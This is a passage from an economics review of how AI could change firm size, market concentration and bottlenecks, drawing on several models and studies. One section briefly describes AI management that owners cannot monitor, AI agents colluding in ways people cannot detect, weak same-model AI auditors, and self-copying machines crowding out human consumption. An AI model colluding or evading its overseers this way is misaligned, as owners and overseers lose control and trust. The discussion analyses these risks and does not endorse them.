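Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms on average, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. The model supports the predictions about firm size and local managers fairly directly, because a manager who gives up the café stops running a separate business. It gives weaker support for concentrated industries, because it includes only one headquarters and so can't show whether one chain would survive or fifty. The model's results also depend on values of λ and α that nobody seems to have measured.

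### Early evidence

Retailing has the clearest examples of decisions moving to headquarters. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies built a computer system and used it to tell each store when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said that a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and managers at headquarters came to decide what each store stocked and how much.

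American retail sales became much more concentrated over the same decades. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest retailers' share rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees made more than half of sales in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. Across the whole private sector, the four largest firms' share of an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

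The stories about Mrs. Fields and Walmart are better evidence for the theory than these figures, because they show computers taking over decisions that local managers used to make. Sales can become concentrated for other reasons, such as acquisitions. "Add-on" deals, in which a private-equity owner buys a company to combine with one it already owns, rose from 43% of buyouts in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020.

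Heavy users of information technology did grow larger, but mainly in sales rather than staff. That could mean each worker got more done, or only that the firms bought more from suppliers. Information technology hasn't always centralised firms either. *The Headless Firm* (2026) cites Brynjolfsson and Hitt's earlier finding that it decentralised them.

There is much less evidence about AI itself. In Project Vend, the AI developer Anthropic let one of its models make the key decisions for a small online shop. The shop made no profit, and some of the model's choices were absurd. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think a later version could do much better, and they warn that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

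### Where local decisions would survive

People may keep an advantage in work that requires dexterity or reading faces, and in rare situations with little training data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of radiologists, who know many unusual cases that barely appear in a model's training data. They expect this advantage to shrink as AI becomes able to learn from fewer examples.

Distance would matter even if AI made every decision. A message between Earth and Mars can take more than 20 minutes each way, so a rover can't wait for instructions. Trading programs and combat drones may have to react within milliseconds. Local decisions may also work better during upheaval, when conditions change too quickly for a central plan.

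Law and public preference could keep people in charge too. Competition authorities can block mergers, privacy rules can stop a firm from pooling its data, and licensing rules can require a human doctor or pilot. People may want a human judge to pass sentence even if an AI would do it just as well.

Most of these exceptions protect local decisions without protecting separate organisations. A rover on Mars steers itself, but it still belongs to the space agency that sent it. A giant firm could likewise let its AI workers decide things locally and still own all the ability. Merger control and limits on pooling data do more to keep ability spread across separate organisations. Unforeseen events might too, since contracts between AI agents can't cover everything and somebody needs the right to decide what happens in the cases they leave out.

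### The boundary between firm and market

A firm also has to choose which work to do itself and which to buy from others. Hadfield and Koh argue that many limits on a firm's size come from human nature. AI workers can exchange information almost instantly, and a developer can try to design their goals so that they don't shirk.

Hadfield and Koh expect AI to help firms grow within an industry through what they call an "automation feedback loop". AI workers produce data as they work, the firm uses the data to improve them, and every copy gets the improvement. More data brings diminishing returns when a firm uses it to forecast demand, but Hadfield and Koh argue that AI workers would keep improving. They offer no measurements of how long the improvement would continue.

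AI might also help a firm enter other industries, because skills learned in one industry may transfer to another and it may become cheaper for one firm to maintain unrelated skills. In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, an economy shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. If the real economy behaved like this, firms could stay much the same size for years before the change, with little warning that it was coming.

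Hadfield and Koh point out that large firms don't necessarily have market power. Suppose fifty industries each have one dominant specialist, and five conglomerates that each sell in every industry then replace them. Ability is now in five organisations instead of fifty, but customers in each industry can choose from five sellers instead of one.

AI could also shift work out of firms. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to make it cheaper to find trading partners, communicate with them and write contracts. A carmaker might then buy a part under a very detailed contract instead of making it. In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, a published comment on Hadfield and Koh's chapter, Kevin Bryan (2025) asks who would sign a 20,000-page contract that no human could understand, and whether the signatory should be liable for it.

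Bryan also sees obstacles inside firms. Employees may hide how much a new part would improve production, or lobby the AI because its choice affects their careers. Firms also have to change their habits and rules, which can take decades. The tractor, for example, gave farmers little more than a quicker trip to market until others had developed suitable ploughs, storage and repair services. A fully automated firm would avoid the problems with employees but would still have to deal with customers and regulators.

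Fast communication doesn't clearly favour big firms. Two companies that rent the same model could, in principle, exchange information as easily as two departments of one company, but they would hesitate because each has secrets to protect. A single firm's advantage therefore comes partly from common ownership, and better ways to share data safely would reduce that advantage.

### Shared errors

A hundred human managers make different mistakes. If each has a 5% chance of badly misjudging next year's demand, and their errors are independent, about five will get it wrong. If the managers are copies of one AI that all reason alike from the same information, there is a 5% chance that all hundred will. The average loss is the same, but a firm run by the copies might not survive a year in which they are all wrong.

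Shared errors also make checking less useful. Three independent reviewers who are each wrong 10% of the time will reach a wrong majority decision 2.8% of the time, but three copies with exactly the same blind spots will still be wrong 10% of the time. Real copies would fall in between, because a firm can give them different information or ask them to take opposing sides. Hadfield and Koh warn that such errors could spread across the economy if many firms used the same AI. They compare this to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

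A firm could protect itself by using several different models, but it would lose some of the easy communication between exact copies that was supposed to let it grow so large.

### Owners who cannot follow the management

Patel expects AI to remove conflicts of interest between workers and managers, but in a footnote he predicts a worse conflict between the AI management and the shareholders. The management would know everything about the firm, while the shareholders would know "roughly nothing". They would have trouble telling whether a plan was good for them, or even what the management was trying to achieve.

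Owners could use another AI as an auditor, but it would be a poor safeguard if it came from the same model. Hadfield and Koh also note that AI agents might collude in ways that people can't detect. Owners can compare their firm's profits with those of its rivals, but that becomes harder as the firm absorbs them. Cautious owners might therefore limit how much they let the AI decide, which would slow the firm's growth. If they didn't, an organisation could hold a great deal of ability that its legal owners have little control over.

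### Plans without prices

Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that a planned economy has no real prices for machines and factories, because nobody buys or sells them, and that planners therefore can't tell which way of making something wastes the least. A firm that made everything it used would have a similar problem. Suppose headquarters sets the price its robot division pays for chips, and the division uses twice as many as it should. The firm's profit would suffer, but headquarters might not find out why.

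Better computing helps with part of this. Soviet planners couldn't solve equations for millions of products, whereas technology companies now routinely solve planning problems with millions of variables. But a plan also needs a reliable measure of success. Branwen describes a choice between fast internal measures that can mislead and a slow outside test that is hard to cheat. A company can check its number of daily users every morning, but having users doesn't guarantee a profit. Bankruptcy is much harder to dispute, but it doesn't show which of the company's millions of decisions were bad.

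His example of how the two can work together is a set of AI agents that learned to play capture the flag in the video game Quake. Wins were too rare and uninformative to teach the agents much, so they learned from points scored during play. But an agent could collect points and still lose, so the training method also replaced weaker agents with altered copies of better ones. Profit and loss can correct a firm's internal targets in the same way, though slowly. Sears, the American retailer, took decades to fail, and a giant firm with large reserves and few rivals might last even longer with a bad plan.

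Copying makes the outside test more important. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for people or more AI. If nobody can reliably spot the machines that copy themselves too readily, those machines take over and human consumption falls to zero. A firm that reproduced whichever divisions grew fastest could have a milder version of the same problem.

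Patel suggests that an AI firm might give more money and computing power to departments that perform well, much as a market does. Headquarters would still have to measure their performance. It could buy some of each input from independent suppliers and compare their prices with the firm's own costs, but those suppliers would have to remain capable of doing the work, so some ability would stay outside the firm.

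## Why ability might spread instead

Patel's giant firm is powerful because it can run a million copies of an excellent AI engineer. But if competitors can rent the underlying model, even a five-person firm can use the same engineer for an afternoon. Employing experts would then stop being an advantage, because every competitor could have them too.

Large organisations have an edge in expertise today partly because they have enough work to keep a full-time specialist busy. Suppose a tax specialist costs $200,000 a year and works 2,000 hours. A bank with enough tax questions to fill those hours pays $100 an hour. A bakery with 20 hours of questions would pay $10,000 an hour if it employed the specialist, so it pays an accountancy firm's mark-up or does without. A rented AI specialist would cost both the same per question, provided good models stay cheap to rent or free to download.

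Most large companies already use the same models as everyone else. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed around 100 Fortune 500 companies and found that 94% used existing general-purpose models and only 6% were building their own specialised ones (cited in Ide and Talamàs, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*).

### Knowledge that leaves headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's case for centralisation starts from the idea that AI lets headquarters acquire know-how that only local managers have. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on their chapter, the economist Avi Goldfarb replies that headquarters already has much unwritten knowledge. In a restaurant franchise, for example, the manual already covers many local decisions, and the skills that are hard to write down are headquarters' skills in marketing and supply chains. With a capable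 AI, the owner of one restaurant could forecast demand and manage stock without the chain's help.

In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, this would raise α, the fraction of productivity that a manager keeps when working alone. If α rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain from joint direction needed to guarantee that central ownership is better would rise from 1.6 times to 3.4 times. But AI might also make joint direction more productive, so the outcome depends on whether it improves joint direction or working alone more.

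Goldfarb also expects AI to let one person do work that used to need whole departments. He cites an innovation challenge in which individuals with AI matched teams without it. This result is encouraging for small firms, but they will be competing with teams that also have AI.

Sam Altman has predicted one-person companies worth a billion dollars. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat this as a sign of centralisation, while Goldfarb thinks it could equally be radical decentralisation. Which it is depends on how many such companies there are, since three might concentrate ability but a hundred thousand would probably spread it.

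Small firms can also get some of the benefits of coordination without joining a larger one. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which provides software for online shops, give millions of sellers tools for logistics, payments and analytics. The sellers still decide what to sell, though they depend heavily on the platform.

All this requires wide access to AI, and Goldfarb notes that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason to expect access to be limited. By late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI. By 2000, over 90% of large American establishments used the internet for basic services. Neither figure shows that small organisations keep up with large ones, because someone who drafts emails with AI counts as a user, and so does a bank with thousands of AI workers.

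Goldfarb warns that wide access would also spread dangerous abilities, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks. If governments restricted the most capable models for that reason, the organisations allowed to use them would gain an advantage.

### Cheaper dealings between firms

A firm that can easily buy what it needs has less reason to be large. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to make searching, bargaining and contracting much cheaper, partly because an agent's time costs little. A human buyer might ask five suppliers for a quote, while an agent could ask thousands and keep negotiating with many of them for months.

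Agents could also reduce the advantage of experience. A large manufacturer buys machines every week, but a small one may buy a machine once in ten years and not know what a good deal looks like. An agent trained on millions of transactions could give the small manufacturer the bargaining skill of a frequent buyer.

Shahidi and colleagues predict that AI will change what firms make themselves and what they buy, but not that large firms will shrink. By Coase's reasoning, large firms would shrink if AI cut the cost of trading between firms by more than the cost of organising work inside them.

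Suppose a company can organise its legal work internally for $60,000 a year, or spend $100,000 finding and managing outside lawyers. The legal work itself costs the same either way, so the company does it internally. AI could then change the costs in three ways:

| Effect of AI | Cost of organising it inside | Cost of dealing with outsiders | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves both costs | $30,000 | $50,000 | Inside |
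| Cuts inside costs by 50%, outside costs by 80% | $30,000 | $20,000 | Outside |
| Cuts inside costs by 80%, outside costs by 50% | $12,000 | $50,000 | Inside |

If AI cuts both costs by the same percentage, no work moves into or out of companies, however large the saving. With the cuts in the second row, a company should start buying any service whose internal cost used to be more than 40% of the cost of dealing with outsiders. With the cuts in the third row, the same rule works in reverse, and companies start doing in-house the work they used to buy.

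There are good reasons to expect large savings inside firms. *The Headless Firm* discusses a theory in which some information is lost at each level of a hierarchy. If 90% survives each level, 59% is left after five levels. If AI raised the survival rate to 98%, about 90% would be left, and a firm could have many more levels before it lost as much information as before.

*The Headless Firm* predicts smaller firms in fields where knowledge changes quickly. A large firm has more old systems that depend on one another, so the cost of continually rewriting them grows faster than the firm does. Where knowledge is stable, as in logistics, manufacturing and routine transactions, the paper predicts that AI will produce larger firms. The argument seems plausible, though AI may also make old systems much cheaper to rewrite.

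Markets have problems of their own. When asking for a quote or applying for a job takes almost no effort, far more people do it. AI-written applications can already overwhelm an employer, and suppliers who receive thousands of automated requests might reply only to customers they know. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues note that the internet largely didn't remove price differences, although many economists once expected it to do so by making search easy.

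The agents might not be equally good for everyone either. A large company could pay for more computing power when its agent negotiates an important deal. A platform's agent may steer users towards whatever benefits the platform. Shahidi and colleagues also warn that if agent providers need to own the underlying models, the agent industry could become as concentrated as the model industry.

Nobody seems to have measured how much AI reduces both kinds of cost in the same firms, so the test has no clear answer yet.

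### Workers, solvers and the size of firms

Ide and Talamàs explain firm size by the time experts spend helping others. In their model, each person has a knowledge level *z* between 0 and 1, the share of problems they can solve alone. Less knowledgeable people become workers, who each take on one problem, and more knowledgeable people become solvers, who help workers when they get stuck.

Each request for help uses up a fraction *h* of a solver's time, even if the solver doesn't know the answer. A solver therefore has time for this many workers:

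n(z) = 1 / (h(1 − z))

If *h* is 0.5 and the workers can solve half of their problems alone, one solver can help four workers. With a solver whose knowledge is 0.9, the team solves 3.6 problems on average, compared with 2.9 if all five people worked alone. More knowledgeable workers ask for help less often, so a solver can support more of them.

Ide and Talamàs then let every firm rent AI workers that all have the same knowledge. They first consider autonomous AI, which can take on problems itself as well as help others. Its effect on firms depends on whether it knows as much as workers did before AI or as much as solvers did.

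"Basic" AI, which knows as much as a worker, makes routine labour cheap. The best solvers switch to supervising AI, and the best human workers become solvers for the remaining workers. IESE Business School illustrates this with a law firm, where associates are the workers and partners are the solvers. The strongest associates become partners, so the remaining associates know less, and the newest partners know less than partners used to. Firms become smaller and less productive.

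"Advanced" AI, which knows as much as a solver, has the opposite effect. It takes over helping the least knowledgeable workers, and the weakest human solvers go back to routine work. These former solvers know a lot for routine workers and rarely need help, so a solver can support more of them and firms can grow.

Ide and Talamàs work through an example with 100 million people, evenly spread knowledge and an *h* of 0.5. The firm counts below are theirs, and the outputs follow from the model's formulas. The table leaves out anyone, human or AI, who works alone.

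| | Before AI | Basic AI (knowledge 0.425) | Advanced AI (knowledge 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 23.6 million | 46.7 million | 29.3 million |
| Output of the smallest firm | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Output of the largest firm | 8.5 | 3.5 | 13.3 |

With advanced AI, the number of firms rises even though the smallest and largest firms both get bigger. This is possible because about half of the firms have an AI solver, which frees people to be workers.

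The largest firms grow very quickly as AI gets close to solving every problem. If AI can solve 99% of problems, one top human solver can supervise 200 AI workers, and at 99.9% that person can supervise 2,000. Economists call this "scale without mass", or very large output with very few employees.

Such a firm would have little market power in this model. With 2,000 AI workers, it produces 2,000 units of output and pays about 1,998 of them to rent computing power. The human solver gets the other two, which is no more than the same person would earn with 200 AI workers. Anyone else with the same knowledge could rent the same AI and do equally well.

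The model assumes that every firm has equal access to AI, so it can't show what happens if one organisation keeps a better model to itself. It also assumes perfect competition and allows only two layers in each firm, which rules out the giant hierarchies that Patel imagines. But it does show that equal access to AI doesn't guarantee small firms.

The results change if AI can only give advice, either because of its limits or because the law requires a person to do the work. Such AI benefits the least knowledgeable people most, because it helps them without competing for their jobs. The largest firms grow, while the smallest shrink if the AI knows as much as a worker and grow if it knows as much as a solver. It never creates a huge firm with one employee, because it can't do the routine work.

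Autonomous AI produces more in total than AI that only gives advice, but it mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people. A government that restricted AI to giving advice would reduce inequality but also output. The same autonomous AI could make firms smaller in a rich country with a highly educated workforce, where it might be basic compared with what workers know, and larger in a poorer country, where it might be advanced.

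### Smaller gaps between workers

Most of the evidence that AI levels ability comes from people working with an AI assistant. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an assistant that advised them during conversations. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, according to the summary in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026). Novices and less skilled agents gained roughly 30–34%, while the most experienced gained little.

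People who do the same job at the same company already have fairly similar skills, because the company chose them. Cruces and colleagues therefore ran an experiment outside firms, with 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina, between September and November 2025. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, and had to study several sources of information and reply with a diagnosis and a proposed solution. A randomly chosen group had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. All participants could earn up to about $18 for good work.

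The researchers compared people who had completed more than half of a degree or other post-school course with people who had less education. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread). With AI, both groups did much better and the gap shrank by about three-quarters, to 0.139.

The participants then answered questions about the problem without AI. Those who had used the assistant did no worse than those who hadn't, and the less educated kept a small part of their gain. But among people who had used AI, the more educated were again ahead, by 0.200 standard deviations, so most of the levelling seems to require continued access to AI.

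Other studies have found the opposite. Cruces and colleagues cite research on more than 160,000 software developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones. The Argentine task also needed no knowledge of a particular company or field, which probably made it unusually easy for AI to help beginners.

Ide and Talamàs point out that experiments of this kind test assistants that help a person, whereas autonomous AI might do the beginner's job instead. They cite a study which found that, after ChatGPT's release, employers advertised fewer entry-level office jobs and more executive ones. This fits their prediction for basic autonomous AI, though other changes in the economy could also explain it.

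### From workers to firms

If AI narrows the gaps between workers, a firm gains less from hiring the best ones. In the Argentine experiment, an employer that hired only from the more educated group would have had a lead of 0.548 standard deviations without AI, but only 0.139 with it. A smaller gap would greatly benefit a small firm that can't attract top graduates.

However, a firm can use AI to copy its best workers. Suppose two call centres have 1,000 agents each. At the first, 100 experts each resolve four issues an hour and the other agents each resolve two. At the second, every agent resolves two. The first firm trains an AI assistant on its experts' conversations, and its other agents improve to 3.5 issues an hour. The second rents a general assistant, and its agents improve to 2.5.

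| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| First firm: experts / other agents | 4 / 2 | 4 / 3.5 |
| First firm: average | 2.2 | 3.55 |
| Second firm: average | 2 | 2.5 |
| First firm's lead | 10% | 42% |

The gap between workers at the first firm almost disappears, while its lead over the second firm quadruples. A study of the first firm alone would find strong evidence of levelling. If the experts left, the firm would also keep their methods, which it would have lost before AI.

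The second firm could catch up by hiring a few of those experts and training its own assistant on their work. Through the assistant, they could improve the work of all 1,000 agents, whereas before AI they would barely have changed the firm's average performance. The company that supplies the first firm's assistant might also learn from its conversations and sell the improved version to other firms. Whether the lead lasts therefore depends partly on employment contracts and on who may reuse the data.

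The performance gap between businesses can also widen when they all have the same AI assistant. Cruces and colleagues describe a field experiment that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs business advice from an AI. The advice had no significant effect on average revenue or profit, but entrepreneurs who were already doing well gained and those doing badly lost.

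## Why other inputs might cap the gains

The case for giant firms and the case for small ones both assume that organisations can do far more once expertise is cheap. That assumption may be wrong if expertise isn't what organisations lack most.

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), compares the problem to an air force, which needs planes as well as pilots. Once every plane has a pilot, hiring another achieves little. Economists would say that the marginal return to pilots, meaning the gain from adding one more while everything else stays the same, has fallen to almost nothing. Amodei asks what the marginal returns to intelligence would be if AI were smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and ran as millions of copies. He lists five things that could hold it back:

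- The outside world is slow. Cells grow at their own speed, and many experiments can't start until an earlier one has finished.
- The necessary data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a vastly better forecaster would see only slightly further ahead.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
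- Physics sets limits of its own, such as the minimum energy that a computation needs.

Cells take as long to grow in a rich laboratory as in a poor one, so delays like this make better AI less valuable and keep the leaders closer to everyone else, though they limit speed more than volume. More intelligence can't shorten a five-year drug trial to one year, but a company with enough money can run fifty trials at once. Data and legal permission affect concentration differently, because one organisation can have them while others don't.

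### What a firm needs besides intelligence

Most of the limits on Amodei's list come from a firm's surroundings. Chatterji and colleagues look for limits inside the firm, and start by adding intelligence, *I*, to the usual inputs of capital, *K*, and labour, *L*:

Y = A(I) · F(K, L, I)

Intelligence can raise a firm's output by doing work directly, as labour does, or by finding better ways to use the firm's other inputs, which raises its general productivity. If intelligence became so plentiful that one more unit added nothing, competition would push its price towards zero. Firms could then have more good ideas than ever and still struggle to profit from them, because the profits might go to the owners of inputs that were still scarce.

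One scarce input could be knowledge of the particular firm. Chatterji and colleagues retell the story of engineers at the Japanese company Matsushita who were trying to build a home bread-making machine in 1985. They X-rayed their dough and a master baker's, compared the two and still couldn't see what they were doing wrong. One of the team, Ikuko Tanaka, then spent months as the baker's apprentice and noticed a particular way of stretching and twisting the dough. It took another year to build that motion into the machine. Better analysis of the X-rays might have helped, but the team mainly needed someone to watch the baker at work.

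A firm also has to reorganise before it can use much intelligence. Chatterji and colleagues describe a firm as a network of steps that turn inputs into products. Speeding up an early step achieves little if the later ones can't keep up, so they expect AI to bring larger gains near the end of the process. Building new processes also takes skilled people away from current work. Start-ups have less to rebuild, but large firms may have better access to computing power and closer relations with AI developers. Their chapter presents these ideas as research questions and has no data on which effect is larger.

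### Speeding up half of a job

Suppose a surveyor spends five hours inspecting a building and five hours writing the report. If AI makes the writing 100 times faster, it takes three minutes. The whole job then takes 5.05 hours instead of ten, which is 1.98 times as fast. Even if the writing took no time, the job would be only twice as fast, because the inspection would still take five hours.

Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of a job *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

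1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Under this formula, having the best AI may give a firm only a small advantage. If a competitor's AI writes 1,000 times faster than a person, ten times the speed of the surveyor's AI, the competitor finishes reports 1.998 times as fast as it did before AI. Its AI writes ten times faster than the surveyor's, but it finishes only about 1% more reports in the same time.

Costs also shift towards the work that AI doesn't make cheaper. If the inspection and the writing of a report each used to cost $500 and AI cuts the writing to $5, the inspection makes up 99% of the remaining cost. Halving the price of AI would then save $2.50 on a $505 report. In what economists call Baumol's cost disease, the activities that are hardest to improve take up a growing share of spending.

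### Weak links

Quality can have bottlenecks too. Suppose a product depends equally on design and testing, and a firm scores *a* on design and *b* on testing. The ordinary average would be a fair measure of the product if strength in one could make up for weakness in the other, but the harmonic mean, 2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*), is more realistic if each depends heavily on the other.

| Scores | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
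|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 and 1 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 90 and 1 | 45.5 | 1.98 |
| 9 and 2 | 5.5 | 3.3 |

The harmonic mean of two scores is never more than twice the lower one, so a firm that scores 9 and 1 gains less than 0.2 by making its better skill ten times better. It gains about 1.5 by raising the weaker skill from 1 to 2. The surveyor's report follows the same rule, since 1.98 is also the harmonic mean of 100 and 1.

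Economists use the term weak-link production for processes in which one poor input can limit the output of the whole. Jones has applied the idea to whole economies, where an unreliable electricity supply can hold back every industry that needs power. An older version is Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of 1993, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In Kremer's theory, the quality of each step multiplies the quality of all the others, so one bad step can ruin excellent work everywhere else.

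Weak links limit what AI can do for any one firm, but they can also widen the gap between firms, because improving one step helps more when the other steps are reliable. Suppose two firms make products in ten steps, and a mistake at any step ruins the product. AI takes over one step and raises its success rate from 90% to 100% at both firms. At the better firm, each of the other nine steps succeeds 99% of the time, so the share of good products rises by 9.1 percentage points. At the worse firm, each of the other steps succeeds 90% of the time, so the share rises by 3.9 points, less than half as much.

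### What happened when coding became faster

Software is a good place to look for these limits, because AI writes code well and programmers' tools record much of what they do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it is added. The company did not limit how much developers used commercial AI coding tools.

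By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. AI probably doesn't explain all of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and found that adoption multiplied output by 1.46. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant, though the researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The gain also depended on the age of the project. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

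The extra code then had to get through review. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a final decision than other changes of similar size by the same developer.

More AI also brought diminishing returns. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the main coding tool rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Some of that spending replaced an older tool, but the added spending still seems to have bought much less than the earlier spending.

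Pull requests are a long way from finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked at later stages of development, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones and compared their activity around the time of adoption. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, or saved changes to the code, by 40%. The total gain was 140% with coding agents that work alongside a programmer and 180% with agents that work alone. But even the 180% gain in commits came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage didn't rise.

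Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. The harmonic mean has an elasticity of 0.5, so their estimate implies an even tighter bottleneck. A rough calculation shows how tight. Let *C* be the amount of coding and *H* everything else that goes into a release, both starting at 1. An elasticity of 0.25 gives

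Releases = (w · C⁻³ + (1 − w) · H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If 180% more coding leads to 30% more releases, the weight on coding, *w*, must be about 0.57. Unlimited coding would then raise releases by only 33%, so developers would already have most of the possible gain. The calculation crudely treats commits as a measure of everything AI contributes, and it holds only while people do the rest of the work.

These figures may understate the benefits. A release can contain more improvements than it used to, and a lot of useful software runs inside companies and never reaches an app marketplace. New apps may also need time to find users. Even so, the usage result is a reason to doubt that output will grow as fast as code, because people have only so many hours to use apps.

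### When AI takes over the slow steps

The company that He and colleagues studied didn't find enough human reviewers to keep up with its developers and let AI do much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Only 21% received a written comment from a human reviewer, down from 39%.

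Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But this measure can miss faults that take months to cause trouble, so nobody knows yet whether the company removed the bottleneck or just checked less carefully. According to MIT Sloan, the GitHub study's researchers also expect better AI to relieve the bottlenecks they found.

Amodei expects other inputs to severely limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but he thinks AI will gradually find ways around most of them, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments. He believes more talented researchers could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as often. He points out that a small number of scientists make many of the breakthroughs, and that scientists knew of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, for about 25 years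 before anyone realised it could edit genes. The CRISPR delay is good evidence that insight can be the scarce input. The concentration of breakthroughs among a few scientists is weaker evidence, because successful scientists also get more money and better laboratories.

If AI does take over the slow steps, most of the gain comes when it takes over the last part of the job. The table applies Amdahl's law to AI that does its share of a job 100 times faster than people would.

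| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Whole job is faster by | Limit with infinitely fast AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 3.9 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 100 times | None |

Bottlenecks limit concentration by keeping competitors close together, but only while they last. A firm that automates 55% of its work is only 11% faster than one that automates 50%. If the first firm reaches 99% and the second 94%, the gap is still five percentage points, but the first firm is about 3.5 times as fast. Years of similar performance would therefore be poor evidence that the firms will stay similar.

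Some steps would stay slow however capable AI became, such as long drug trials and decisions that the law reserves for people.

### Who owns what is scarce

A bottleneck can also make its owner powerful. Suppose small laboratories design 40 promising drugs a year, and a few large companies have the staff and hospital contacts to test 50. The companies have spare capacity, so a laboratory with a good drug can bargain for a high price. If AI raises the number of designs to 1,000, the companies can still test only 50. The number of drugs tested rises by just 25%, but laboratories must compete for a place in a trial, and the companies can choose the best designs and pay little for them.

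Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, model a similar shift. They assume that AI adds the same amount to every worker's output. If one worker makes 10 units and another makes 5, adding 5 to each reduces the ratio of their outputs from 2 to 1.5. Skill then explains less of the difference between firms, and more of the value goes to those with complementary assets, such as proprietary data, computing power and organisational know-how.

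In the model, a firm's output depends on these assets, *K*, on how capable AI is, *A*, and on labour, *L*:

Y = K^η · A^γ · L^β

The exponent η is the percentage by which output rises when assets (K) rise by 1%. Once each firm has hired the most profitable number of workers, its profit is proportional to K^(η/(1−β)). Chen and Meng set β at 0.55 and estimate that AI raises η from 0.14 to 0.32, which raises the exponent on profit from about 0.32 to 0.72. A firm with ten times the assets of another would then earn about 5.2 times the profit, compared with about 2.1 times before AI.

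The gap in profits more than doubles, but the larger firm doesn't keep increasing its lead. It has ten times the assets but only 5.2 times the profit, so if both firms reinvest the same share of their profits, the smaller firm's assets grow by a higher percentage each year. Concentration reinforces itself only when the exponent relating profit to assets is above 1, because the larger firm then earns more per unit of assets. With β at 0.55, η must be above 0.45 for this to happen.

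Chen and Meng conclude that the economy is below this threshold, but their 95% range for the exponent, 0.62 to 1.85, includes values well past it. They chose the model's values to match six published statistics, such as the revenue share of the top four firms in AI-intensive industries, and didn't follow firms as they adopted AI. They also suggest that concentration could become self-reinforcing if AI replaced workers and β fell. Their formula implies the opposite, because a lower β raises the threshold for η, which would be 0.55 at a β of 0.45.

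Good open-weight models could lower η, because firms could use them without large investments of their own. But these models wouldn't help a small laboratory run a large drug trial.

Owning a bottleneck can also bring in money without adding ability, as when a landlord raises the rent on a city's only laboratory space. The drug companies are different because nobody else can run the trials, so they decide which of the 1,000 designs could become medicines.

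Many complements to AI don't belong to large organisations. Chatterji and colleagues note that a firm can't fully own what its employees know about its business. If that knowledge is what makes AI useful, the employees can ask for higher pay or take some of it to a competitor. And if AI makes building design almost free, the scarce input might be electricians and bricklayers, most of whom could work for any local builder.

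## Do many AI workers combine well enough to favour giant firms?

An organisation with all the data, equipment and legal permission it needs must still get its AI workers to combine their work. If a thousand of them on one project achieve little more than ten would, a giant firm has little advantage over a small one. Imas and colleagues built an economic model that separates competence, how well a worker does a task alone, from coordination, how well workers combine their work as their number grows. In their model, better competence raises output by the same percentage in firms of every size, while coordination determines whether output per worker rises or falls as a firm grows.

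### The best size for a firm

The model's main example has a formula for output per worker. Let *m* be the number of workers, human and AI together, *L* their competence and γ their average coordination. Then

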